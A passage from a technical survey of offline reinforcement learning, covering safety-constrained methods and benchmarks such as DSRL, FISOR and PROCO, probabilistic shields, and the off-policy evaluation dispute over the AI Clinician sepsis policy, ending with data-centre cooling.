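where J* is the best possible return and J_worst is the lowest true return among policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three policies earns 90, the estimate is 10. If that policy earns only 20, the estimate is 1.25. The check requires running the policies and measuring their true returns, so it is more useful to benchmark designers than to someone with only a dataset.

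Later researchers have mostly responded by changing the tests. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Choi, Jung and colleagues built new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies. They found that existing preference-based methods could not properly learn many of these tasks, even with many human comparisons. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses their Meta-World datasets because algorithms cannot learn the tasks from random or constant rewards.

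This does not contradict the peg result, since the bias comes from how people collect and mark the recordings, and data from the same benchmark can be biased or unbiased. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) also avoids D4RL for most of its tests and uses data from agents that explored without a task reward.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) examines which rewards are most useful to label. It divides a policy's shortfall into a part fixed by the data and a part caused by uncertainty about rewards. From this analysis, it concludes that labels are most valuable in states that the best policy would visit. Since that policy isn't known in advance, the method selects uncertain rewards to label on the way to states that currently seem valuable. In the paper's experiments, it needed fewer labels than competing methods.

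### Does staying within the data make a policy safe?

Li and colleagues also call offline learning "intrinsically safe". If the dataset contains only safe states and some safe policy can stay within the data, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm should rarely enter an unsafe state, whatever the rewards. The algorithm doesn't need a cost function or a cost limit.

The people or programs that made the recordings need not have acted safely, because an engineer can delete the unsafe steps afterwards, but someone has to identify those steps first. If a log includes crashes as ordinary endings, a policy can crash and still stay within the data, which is why Li and colleagues deleted the hopper's falls. They see an advantage in learning without violations where collecting failures would be unethical, as in medicine. Quessy and colleagues, by contrast, want violations in the data so that the agent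 can learn where danger begins.

Li and colleagues tested the claim on 16 datasets for simulated point robots and cars from the SafetyGymnasium benchmark. They deleted every step that had a safety cost, then ran ATAC and PSPI with the true rewards. ATAC stayed within the cost limit of about 34 per episode on nine tasks, and PSPI on six. When they picked the best specialised method for each task, it stayed within the limit on seven. Those methods used the full datasets and were given the cost limits. On the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

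This is a good result for such a simple method, though Li and colleagues describe it as preliminary and it is much weaker than the theorem's guarantee. The training data contained no costly steps, yet even ATAC's safest policy incurred a cost of about 17 per episode. The theory leaves out how hard it is to find a policy that stays within the data. With continuous positions, a neural network may also treat the gap left around a hazard as similar to the safe positions on either side.

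The experiment used true rewards, so it does not test whether a policy stays safe when the rewards are wrong. The locomotion results do test this, and they depend heavily on the data. With wrong rewards, the policies ATAC learned from the walker's random data fell after an average of 150 to 231 steps out of 1,000. They stayed up far longer than the 20 steps in the recordings, but they were hardly safe.

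Broader data can weaken the protection further, because the constraint rules out only behaviour that is missing from the data. A near miss that caused no damage carries no penalty and stays in the dataset. If the reward favours speed too strongly, the policy may learn to repeat the near miss.

Bias in the data can also favor the wrong behavior. Suppose a drone earns 1 for landing, and the recorder switches off after it lands at step 3 without marking the landing as a success. Flights that hover without landing run for all ten steps and earn nothing. If the algorithm values each missing step at −1, landing scores 1 − 7 = −6 and hovering scores 0, so the drone learns to hover even though the reward is correct. The double robustness claim does not cover this case because it assumes the data include everything the best policy would do, and these data omit what happens after landing.

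Li and colleagues warn that the same mechanism can preserve social biases in recorded decisions. If the records never show a group receiving a treatment, a pessimistic policy will avoid giving that group the treatment, and relabelling the rewards cannot easily correct this.

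## Recorded driving and navigation data with safety costs

Pessimism can keep a policy close to safe recordings without any safety labels, but it doesn't separate near misses from careful driving if the data contain both. If each recorded step has a cost as well as a reward, an algorithm can learn which behaviour to avoid, and the designer can set how much of it is acceptable. Researchers usually test such algorithms on DSRL, a collection of datasets from 38 simulated tasks introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023).

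### Tasks, recordings and scores

The tasks come from three simulators:

- **SafetyGymnasium** has 21 tasks. In 16 of them, a simple point robot or a car has to reach goals, press buttons, push a box or circle an area, and it incurs a cost for entering a hazard or crossing a boundary. In the other five, walking, hopping or swimming robots have to move fast without breaking a speed limit.
- **BulletSafetyGym** has eight similar tasks with shorter episodes, for balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots.
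- **MetaDrive** has nine driving tasks, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three densities of traffic.

Software agents, not people, drove these vehicles. Liu and colleagues trained the agents online with seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms, varied the cost limit during training, and recorded more than 75,000 episodes. They then thinned out episodes with similar returns and costs, so that each dataset ranges from cautious to reckless behaviour. The datasets therefore contain many accidents, which real records often do not, and they exist only because the agents could explore in a simulator.

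Liu and colleagues score a policy by running it for 20 episodes and dividing its average cost by the cost limit, so a result below 1 counts as safe. They scale the return so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. They test each method at three limits (20, 40 and 80 per episode in SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other simulators) and publish the average over all three.

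That average can hide a violation. A policy with a cost of 30 under every SafetyGymnasium limit scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. These average 0.875, which counts as safe, even though the policy exceeded the strictest limit by 50%.

### The Lagrangian method on fixed data

The usual way to enforce a cost limit κ is the Lagrangian method, which is the adaptive fine from the earlier example of a self-driving car. The policy maximises

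E[return] − λ · (E[total cost] − κ)

where λ is the fine for each unit of cost. During training, the algorithm keeps adjusting the fine:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (estimated cost − κ))

Here η is a small step size. The fine rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise, but never below zero.

Suppose the limit is 20. A car can cut corners for a return of 100 and a cost of 40, or drive carefully for a return of 70 and a cost of 10. With no fine (λ = 0), cutting corners is better, but its cost exceeds the limit by 20, so λ rises. At λ = 1 both ways of driving are worth 80, and above that the car drives carefully.

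In online training, the car cuts corners and the algorithm measures the cost of 40. In offline training, both the return and the cost are estimates, and the policy is optimised for a high estimated return and a low estimated cost. It therefore tends to choose actions whose returns the reward critic overestimates and whose costs the cost critic underestimates. If the cost critic estimates the cost of cutting corners at 15, which is 5 below the limit, the algorithm lowers λ to zero and the car cuts corners. An overestimated return makes this more likely because it can draw the policy towards unrecorded manoeuvres, where the cost estimates are least reliable.

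Errors in the cost estimates can also make an unsafe policy appear to meet the cost limit. If a cost critic underestimates every cost by 10, a policy with a true cost of 30 passes a limit of 20, whereas overestimating every return by 10 doesn't change which action is best. Liu and colleagues see this as the main difficulty for methods based on Q-functions, since overestimating costs instead produces policies that hardly do anything.

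The experiments combined the Lagrangian method with BCQ, which samples actions like those in the data, and with BEAR, which also keeps the policy close to the data. They also included three methods that handle the limit differently.

### Penalties, weights and requests

Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) replaces the adjustable fine with a cut-off. It trains a second critic, Q_c, to estimate the future cost of each action, and changes the target for the reward critic to

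r + γ · 1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ) · Q(s′, a′)

If the next action has a value of 50 but an estimated cost above the limit, 1(…) is 0 and the action contributes nothing to the target. CPQ also raises the estimated cost of actions unlike those in the data, much as conservative Q-learning lowers their estimated value. However, a neural network that raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions may also raise it for familiar ones, so that every action appears unsafe.

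COptiDICE works with the share of time that a policy spends on each state and action. As in the coverage coefficient, let d(s, a) be that share for the new policy and μ(s, a) the share in the dataset. The algorithm looks for the weights

w(s, a) = d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Once the algorithm has a weight w for each recorded step, it can estimate the new policy's average reward and cost from the recorded steps alone, by averaging w · r and w · c, where r is a step's reward and c is its cost. Suppose half of the recorded steps are fast, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.2, and the other half are slow, with a reward of 1 and no cost. Weights of 0.5 for fast steps and 1.5 for slow ones reduce the average cost per step from 0.1 to 0.05 and the average reward from 1.5 to 1.25.

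The weights also have to be achievable, since a car can't spend time in a street without first driving there. COptiDICE adds this as a constraint, penalises weights far from those of the data, and then clones the recorded actions in proportion to their weights. This avoids a search for the action with the highest Q-value, but the algorithm still has to estimate the weights with a neural network.

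The constrained decision transformer extends the decision transformer by letting the user request a total cost as well as a return. If the user requests a return of 50 and a cost of 10, and the first step yields a reward of 1 and a cost of 2, the network's next input is a return of 49 and a cost of 8. The same trained network can serve several cost limits, whereas the other methods need retraining for each one.

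A request for a high return and no cost may be impossible to meet, so the training data include artificial requests of this kind, paired with recordings that meet the requested cost. The method can also learn unsafe behavior from lucky outcomes. If a reckless driver happened to avoid an accident, the recording is labelled with a high return and a low cost, and the network learns to drive recklessly when asked for safe, fast driving.

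### Results on DSRL

The table gives the average return and cost of each method in each simulator. The last column counts the SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym tasks on which the average cost was below the limit. "Safe cloning" copies only the recordings whose total cost was within the limit.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium: return, cost | BulletSafetyGym: return, cost | MetaDrive: return, cost | Tasks within the limit, of 29 |
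|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all recordings | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 | 7 |
| Safe cloning | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 | 23 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 | 14 |
| BCQ with a Lagrangian | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 | 7 |
| BEAR with a Lagrangian | 0.39, 2.70 | 0.48, 3.80 | 0.02, 0.39 | 5 |
| CPQ | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 | 11 |
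| COptiDICE | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 | 8 |

Only safe cloning, the simplest of the methods that use costs, had an average cost below the limit in all three simulators. It uses the cost labels once, to discard recordings, and never estimates a cost. Liu and colleagues write that it stayed below the limit on all tasks, but in their results it exceeded the limit on 6 of the 29. Its safety also came at the expense of returns, which were especially low in MetaDrive.

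The constrained decision transformer earned much more reward, and its costs were close to the limits. Zuxin Liu led the work on both this method and the benchmark. CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the limit on one of the car's button tasks. In MetaDrive it incurred almost no cost but earned less reward than the worst recordings, probably because the car barely drove. BCQ with a Lagrangian had a cost 18 times the limit on HalfCheetah's speed-limit task, worse than cloning every recording.

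Task length seems to affect costs as well as returns. Many methods that stayed within the cost limit on BulletSafetyGym's circle tasks exceeded it on nearly identical tasks in SafetyGymnasium. Liu and colleagues attribute this to SafetyGymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps.

The researchers also altered the datasets to imitate faults in real records. Most methods had lower costs when they had more data. In SafetyGymnasium, CPQ's returns fell sharply and its costs rose when up to 10 percent of the high-cost recordings were relabelled as low-cost and high-reward. In BulletSafetyGym, removing the recordings that were both safe and high-reward led most methods to behave unsafely, because the remaining high returns all came with high costs. A company whose drivers earn bonuses for speed might collect data like this.

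Later work still uses the benchmark, including *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024).

### From an average limit to no violations

Even a policy that is truly within its average limit can be dangerous, as in the landing drone example. Nine episodes with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 100 average 10, as do ten episodes with a cost of 10 each, so both sets satisfy a limit of 10. Treating them as equally safe may be acceptable if the cost counts steps spent slightly above a speed limit, but not if it counts steps spent among pedestrians.

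A stricter formulation asks whether the policy ever violates the constraint. Let h(s) be positive if state s is unsafe, and zero or negative otherwise. The feasibility value of a state is

V_h(s) = min over policies of [max over future steps of h]

which is the worst moment ahead if the agent acts as safely as it can. If it is zero or negative, some policy can avoid every violation from there, and the state is feasible. A car speeding towards a wall is still in a safe state a metre before the impact, but the state is infeasible if the car can no longer stop.

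Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe how an algorithm can learn these values from single steps. It uses a version of the Bellman equation in which a maximum replaces the sum:

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max(h(s), V_h(s′))

where V_h(s′) is the lowest Q_h of any action in the next state. Suppose h is 1 after a crash and −1 before it, and γ is 0.9. One step before an unavoidable crash, the value is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. Two steps before, it is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. Both are positive, so the algorithm recognises the danger. But seven steps before the crash the value has dropped below zero and the state looks feasible. With γ at 0.99, the warning extends to 68 steps.

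FISOR, a feasibility-guided method, uses these values to train a diffusion policy by weighted cloning. In feasible states, the policy copies recorded actions that keep the agent in feasible states, with more weight on those that earn a high return. In infeasible states, it ignores the reward and copies the actions that violate the constraint least. FISOR therefore doesn't need a penalty to balance reward against cost, but it has to learn accurately which states are feasible.

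### When the data contain almost no accidents

An algorithm needs examples from both sides of that boundary to learn it, but people who record robots or cars usually try to prevent accidents. Xue and colleagues give the example of an operator who stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle. Every recorded state is safe, but the last few are infeasible, because without the operator the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. If the data contain no collision, an algorithm has no basis for treating those states differently from any others.

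Their method, PROCO, generates the missing accidents in a learned model:

1. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the recorded steps.
2. A large language model receives a written description of the task and its safety rule, and writes a cost function in code. Its instructions are to be stricter than the rule, so that states close to an accident also count as unsafe.
3. The algorithm tests this function on up to 100 recorded unsafe steps, all of which it should flag. It also checks that the function flags neither too many nor too few of the safe steps. If the function fails, the language model receives the results and tries again.
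4. Starting from recorded states, the algorithm simulates short continuations with some random noise in the actions, and keeps those that end in a violation.
5. It learns feasibility values from the recorded and simulated steps. For simulated steps it uses the most dangerous of the networks' predictions.
6. It trains the policy on the recorded actions only, guided by these values.

The strict cost function allows shorter simulations. If a car can no longer stop once it is ten steps from a wall, the model has to predict ten steps to reach the collision, and its errors build up with each step. It only has to predict four steps if the cost function already counts the last six as unsafe.

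Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks from DSRL. They removed all unsafe data from each dataset, apart from the 100 steps for checking the cost function. They then added PROCO to FISOR, to CAPS, which switches between policies, and to LSPC, from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In the table, the cost limit is 1.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 17 | Average return | Average cost |
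|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0 | 0.36 | 4.44 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 1 | 0.57 | 7.84 |
| LSPC | 2 | 0.38 | 6.99 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 0.19 | 1.44 |
| CAPS | 1 | 0.38 | 4.96 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| FISOR | 0 | 0.50 | 10.70 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

FISOR, which is designed to avoid every violation, exceeded the limit on every task when its training data contained no violations. PROCO brought FISOR within the limit on 15 of the tasks, but FISOR's average return fell by almost three quarters. On 5 of those 15 tasks, the return was at most 0.03, on a scale where 0 is the lowest return in the dataset, so some of these policies may have been safe mainly because they achieved so little.

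The test is also less strict than the method's aim. A score of 1 means an average cost of 10 per episode, so the nine harmless episodes and one terrible one would pass.

Cloning did far worse here than safe cloning did on DSRL. The cost limit was stricter, at 10 instead of 20 to 80, but how the researchers prepared the data probably mattered too. Safe cloning discards the whole recording, including the approach to the accident, if its total cost is too high. Removing only the unsafe steps leaves that approach in the data, and the clone copies it. This is a problem for Li and colleagues' suggestion that an engineer can make data safe by deleting the unsafe steps.

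PROCO was substantially less safe without the simulated accidents, and also less safe when the language model did not have to be stricter than the rule or received no feedback. Longer simulations made the navigation policies less safe, because the learned model was less accurate there. Using o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model gave safer results than using DeepSeek R1. With DSRL's full set of accidents restored, PROCO still lowered the cost, but it also lowered the return somewhat.

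PROCO still requires someone to describe what counts as unsafe and to explain what each number in the state means, which is again harder for camera images. It also needs the hundred unsafe steps, which are few enough that an engineer might stage them.

### Costs inferred from bad examples

Other datasets contain accidents, but nobody has marked the steps that caused them. Labelling a whole recording as bad driving is often easier than assigning a cost to every moment of it. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses such labels. Its algorithm receives 50 recordings marked as risky and 200 unmarked ones, a mix of safe and risky, with no reward or cost labels.

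The algorithm compares groups of recordings, which the paper calls bags. If a tenth of the unmarked recordings are safe, a random bag of 8 contains at least one safe recording with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent. With 128 recordings in the bag this is almost certain. A bag of risky recordings should therefore have a higher average cost than a bag of unmarked ones, provided that the risky recordings are about equally bad. A neural network assigns a cost between 0 and 1 to each step, and the algorithm trains it to make

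exp(C_risky) / (exp(C_risky) + exp(C_unmarked))

as large as possible, where each C is the average total cost in a bag. The network can do this only by finding steps that are more common in the risky recordings. (In practice the bags contain short pieces of recordings, which takes less computation.)

The policy then learns to imitate the unmarked recordings, each weighted in proportion to exp(−cost/β). The experiments use β = 0.5, so a recording whose estimated cost is 1 higher than another's gets about a seventh of the weight.

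The next table gives the average cost per episode minus that of a reference policy, trained with COptiDICE on the unmarked recordings with their true rewards and costs. The last column covers the worst fifth of SafeMIL's episodes.

| Task | Cloning | Best of four other methods, including cloning | SafeMIL | SafeMIL, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
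| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 56.5 |
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Point robot, circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 106.5 |
| Point robot, goal | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 40.7 |
| Point robot, buttons | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 | 97.2 |

SafeMIL greatly reduced the safety cost on the speed-limit tasks while keeping most of the return. It did less well on navigation, and a simpler method that compares individual recordings was much safer on the circle task.

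On the button task, SafeMIL's average cost was about 10 below the reference, but in the worst fifth of episodes it was 97 above. The reference is also a weak safety standard. Plain cloning of mixed safe and risky recordings had a lower cost than the reference on this task, and COptiDICE exceeded the limit on most DSRL tasks. A score near zero therefore means that SafeMIL did about as well as a method with full labels, but its policy may still be unsafe.

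The mixture was also artificially clear-cut, since the safe recordings came from the quarter with the lowest costs and the risky ones from the quarter with the highest. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) drop this simplification in *OSIL*, where the unmarked recordings can have any cost as long as their returns are high. OSIL also learns costs by comparing risky recordings with unmarked ones, but it then trains a critic to estimate future costs. It trains the policy by behavior cloning with a penalty for high estimated cost, much like TD3+BC with a cost critic in place of the reward critic.

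Across six DSRL tasks, OSIL's policies were nearly 2.8 times as safe as those of the best competing method, and their costs came close to those of a constrained decision transformer with true labels. On the circle task, safety declined gradually as the number of risky recordings fell from 50 to 5, because fewer recordings show fewer kinds of danger. If a hazard appears in none of them, the recordings give the method no basis for assigning it a high cost.

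Neither method lets the designer set a meaningful safety limit, such as at most one collision in a thousand trips, because the inferred costs rank behaviour by risk but have no unit. OSIL uses the recorded actions as its standard and increases its penalty when the policy's inferred cost is higher than theirs. If most of the unmarked drivers speed, OSIL will therefore treat some speeding as normal.

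Inferring a constraint is harder when all the demonstrations are safe. An algorithm can look for actions that would have earned more reward but the expert never took, and infer that they are forbidden. This requires a known reward, and the inference may be wrong. A driver who never takes a fast side road may think it is dangerous or may not know it exists.

### Shields and guaranteed improvement

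None of these methods guarantees a safe policy from a limited dataset. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) combines two techniques that offer different kinds of guarantees.

Safe policy improvement starts from the policy already in use and looks for a new one whose return is, with high probability, at least that of the old one minus a small allowance. A common version, SPIBB, changes the old policy only where the data are plentiful. If an action appears in a state no more than a set number of times, SPIBB keeps the old policy's probability of choosing it there. "Safe" here refers only to the return, so if the old policy crashes, the new one may too.

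A shield is a list of permitted actions for each state. Galesloot and colleagues build one from the dataset, given the unsafe states, the target states and a list of which transitions are possible. Their algorithm estimates the probability of each transition and puts a margin around it of

√(log(2/δ) / 2N)

where N is the number of times the action appears in that state, and δ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the margin. It then assumes the worst probabilities within the margins and calculates the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. The shield permits an action only if this chance is above 1 − θ.

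Suppose δ is 0.001, θ is 0.2, and an action led to an accident in 2 percent of its recorded uses but was otherwise harmless. With 100 recorded uses, the margin is about 0.195, so the accident rate could be as high as 21.5 percent, which exceeds θ, and the shield blocks the action. With 10,000 uses, the margin is about 0.02, and the shield permits it.

The combined method first applies the shield to the old policy, then improves it using only permitted actions. With a chosen level of confidence (90 percent in the experiments), every permitted action meets the threshold. The improvement guarantee then applies relative to the shielded version of the old policy.

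The threshold applies to each decision separately. Each action's risk is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, without counting the risks it has already taken. An action with a 1 percent chance of an accident meets a θ of 0.2, but a policy that takes such an action 100 times has a 63 percent chance of an accident, even though the shield permits every step. The guarantee also requires each state to have at least one action that meets the threshold. Where none does, the algorithm permits the actions that come closest.

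Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four small problems, including a frozen lake with holes and a maze with two moving ghosts. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the maze, the ten worst shielded policies did better on average than the typical unshielded policy at every dataset size. On the lake, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With enough data, shielded and unshielded methods usually reached similar returns.

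The calculation counts how often each action appears in each state, so it needs a finite list of states. The maze had about 118,000 states. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so the same state almost never occurs twice. To use the shield, an engineer would first have to divide the road and the speeds into cells, and the guarantee would apply to that simplified model of the car.

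## Judging a policy before it acts: sepsis treatment and data-centre cooling

Nearly all the safety results so far came from running a finished policy in a simulator and counting what went wrong. A hospital cannot do this with a new way of treating patients, and a company may have no simulator accurate enough for its machines. They have to either judge the policy from records of what happened under someone else's decisions, which researchers call off-policy evaluation, or let the policy act and watch what happens.

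Two groups of researchers trained policies on real records and faced this choice. One policy recommended drug doses in intensive care, so testing it would have meant using it to treat patients. The other controlled cooling units in a data centre, where engineers could give it control of a few machines at a time.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and as *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains, doctors still disagree about the right balance.

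Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy on 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital. They set up the problem as follows:

- **States.** They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps with 48 measurements each, such as heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group is one state.
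- **Actions.** Each treatment has five dose levels, including none, which gives 25 combinations.
- **Reward.** A patient who is alive after 90 days earns 100 at the end of the record, and one who dies earns −100. Every other step earns 0.

The algorithm counted how often each action led from one state to another, ignored transitions that appeared fewer than five times, and calculated the best policy for the resulting model. The researchers repeated this with 500 different clusterings and kept the policy that looked best on Boston patients held back from training. They then evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, from a database owned by Philips Healthcare. (One of the five authors worked for Philips.)

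On the Philips data, the learned policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give about the doses the policy recommended. The policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17 percent of the time, while the policy recommended them 30 percent of the time.

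We can roughly convert these values into death rates. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, and the average Boston record had about 14 steps. If the outcome comes at step 14, a value of 56.9 means that about 18 percent of patients die, close to the 16 percent who died in hospital. A value of 84.5 means that only about 2 percent die, or 8 percent without discounting. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for more than a decade. Adjusting the doses of two old treatments would be unlikely to save so many patients, so the estimate was probably much too high.

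### Reweighting old records

The estimate came from importance sampling, which gives more weight to the records that the new policy would have been likely to produce. With N records, the estimated value of a new policy π is

V = (1/N) · Σ wₙ · Rₙ

where Rₙ is the return in record n. The weight wₙ is a product over all the steps in that record:

wₙ = ∏ π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

Here π_b is the behaviour policy, which is the doctors' policy. Suppose doctors give a drug to 20 percent of the patients in some state and the new policy would give it to 40 percent. Each treated patient then counts twice, and each untreated patient counts 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 times. If the probabilities are right and the states include everything that matters, the estimate is correct on average.

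Long records are a problem because each record's weight is the product of its weights at every step. Suppose a fixed policy always picks one action in each state, and doctors pick the same action half the time. Over ten steps, the chance that a doctor agrees with the policy throughout is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Of 20,000 records, only about 20 follow the policy to the end. Each of those gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get zero.

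The estimate then depends heavily on chance. If 25 records matched and all the patients survived, the formula would give a value of 128, although the highest possible value is 100. Weighted importance sampling avoids such results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which introduces some bias. But the estimate still depends on about 20 patients. If 18 of them survived, the estimated value is 80 without discounting, and if 17 did, it is 70.

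Komorowski and colleagues used the weighted version. For the evaluation, they also softened the policy so that it took the recommended action 99 percent of the time and another action 1 percent of the time. Every record then gets some weight, but in the ten-step example a single disagreement cuts that weight to about a hundredth, on average. The 20 full matches would still have about 90 percent of the total weight.

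Three researchers who worked on the AI Clinician had already helped to document this problem. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar sepsis policy on the Boston data and evaluated it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero. Their stays in intensive care were also unusually short, at 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the full course of treatment for only 167 patients.

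A bad policy can look good because of which patients' records match it. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' tests, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared better than any other policy, including the doctors'. The only records that match this policy belong to patients who never needed either treatment, and most of them survive.

They found a similar fault in the comparison of doses. When they plotted mortality against the difference between the given and recommended doses, mortality was lowest where the two matched. But the plot had the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a large difference often just means the patient was very sick. The low mortality of patients who received the AI Clinician's recommended doses is therefore weak evidence that those doses helped them.

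### What the doctor saw and the record omits

More records would reduce the role of chance, but they would not remove hidden confounding, which occurs when something missing from the recorded state affects both the treatment and the outcome. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks worse than the measurements suggest and treat that patient more aggressively.

Suppose half of the patients in one state are much sicker than the rest, but the record does not show which. A drug lowers the death rate from 50 to 40 percent among the sicker patients and from 10 to 8 percent among the others. Doctors recognise the sicker patients and give the drug to 90 percent of them, but to only 10 percent of the others.

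| | Death rate in the records | True death rate if all patients were treated this way |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 36.8 percent | 24 percent |
| No drug | 14 percent | 30 percent |

The drug helps every patient, yet in the records the treated patients die more than twice as often. Importance sampling cannot correct this, because it uses only the fact that doctors treated half of the patients in this state. It would estimate a death rate of 14 percent for never using the drug, and a million records would only narrow the confidence interval around the same wrong estimate.

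Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test of the data can show that all confounders have been recorded, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge that. Even recorded information can be lost when an algorithm summarises it. Gottesman's team sorted patients into 100 states by clustering, then repeated the clustering from different random starting points. The policies learned from the new clusterings chose the same treatment as the original policy only 26 percent of the time, although the patients and the algorithm were the same.

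### The dispute over the policy

Within months of the AI Clinician's publication, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the system could harm patients. They found that in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. They also objected to the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers after a vasopressor within one step, the averaged record may show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug. The algorithm could then learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

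Jeter and colleagues re-created the system with 5,366 patients and one-hour steps. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They partly blamed the reward, which depends only on survival and gives the algorithm no credit for keeping blood pressure up.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the re-creation used a different model and a small, unusually sick group of patients, so it showed little about their own policy. They agreed with Gottesman and colleagues that the no-drug policy scored well because the patients whose treatment matched it were healthy. They argued that their own policy could not have benefited in this way because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This answers the specific charge,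 but they also concede that a policy's rank can depend on which patients the method counts, and the AI Clinician's score came from the same method.

They also defended rewarding survival alone. Earlier trials had found that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels could lead to worse long-term survival, so a bonus for normal blood pressure would be a risky shaping term. Rewarding only survival avoids that risk but makes evaluation harder. When the reward comes only at the end of a record, researchers can learn only from records that match the policy throughout, whereas a reward at every step would let them learn something from partial matches.

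Two other points in the reply offer only limited reassurance. Komorowski and colleagues simulated patients with their model and found a mortality of 22.47 percent, compared with 22.5 percent in the data. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the test does not show that the model predicts outcomes under different treatments. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action. Doctors had therefore tried the recommended treatment in those states, but a treatment they choose 5 percent of the time may be one they reserve for unusual patients.

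Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for clinical use. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and said it needed prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients as they are treated. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) later studied whether clinicians accept recommendations from a model based on the system, and *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* measured how the system's suggestions changed the doses doctors prescribed in 24 scenarios taken from old records. These experiments can show whether doctors follow the advice, but not whether patients would live longer if they did. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, still says such policies need prospective evaluation before deployment. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*,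 a review of critical care, reports that most AI models for intensive care remain in development or validation.

### Learning to cool a server room

Testing a policy is less risky in a data centre than in sepsis treatment. Cooling uses 30 to 40 percent of the energy in a typical data centre. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained policies for two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. The rooms host a large video-sharing website, and each has 10 or 11 cooling units that blow air over pipes of cold water. The policy sets each unit's fan speed and water valve, so with 11 units an action consists of 22 numbers.

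The training data were logs taken every five minutes in the two rooms, with about 180,000 records over 20 months from one and about 140,000 over 15 months from the other. Conventional feedback controllers ran the units during that time, each reacting to its own sensors, so the data covered a narrow range of behaviour. Both datasets were also much smaller than the million steps often used for simple simulated robots.

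Offline learning did not spare the engineers the work of designing a reward. Theirs is

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(T_c − ρ_c)) − β₃ Σ o − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(T_l − ρ_l))

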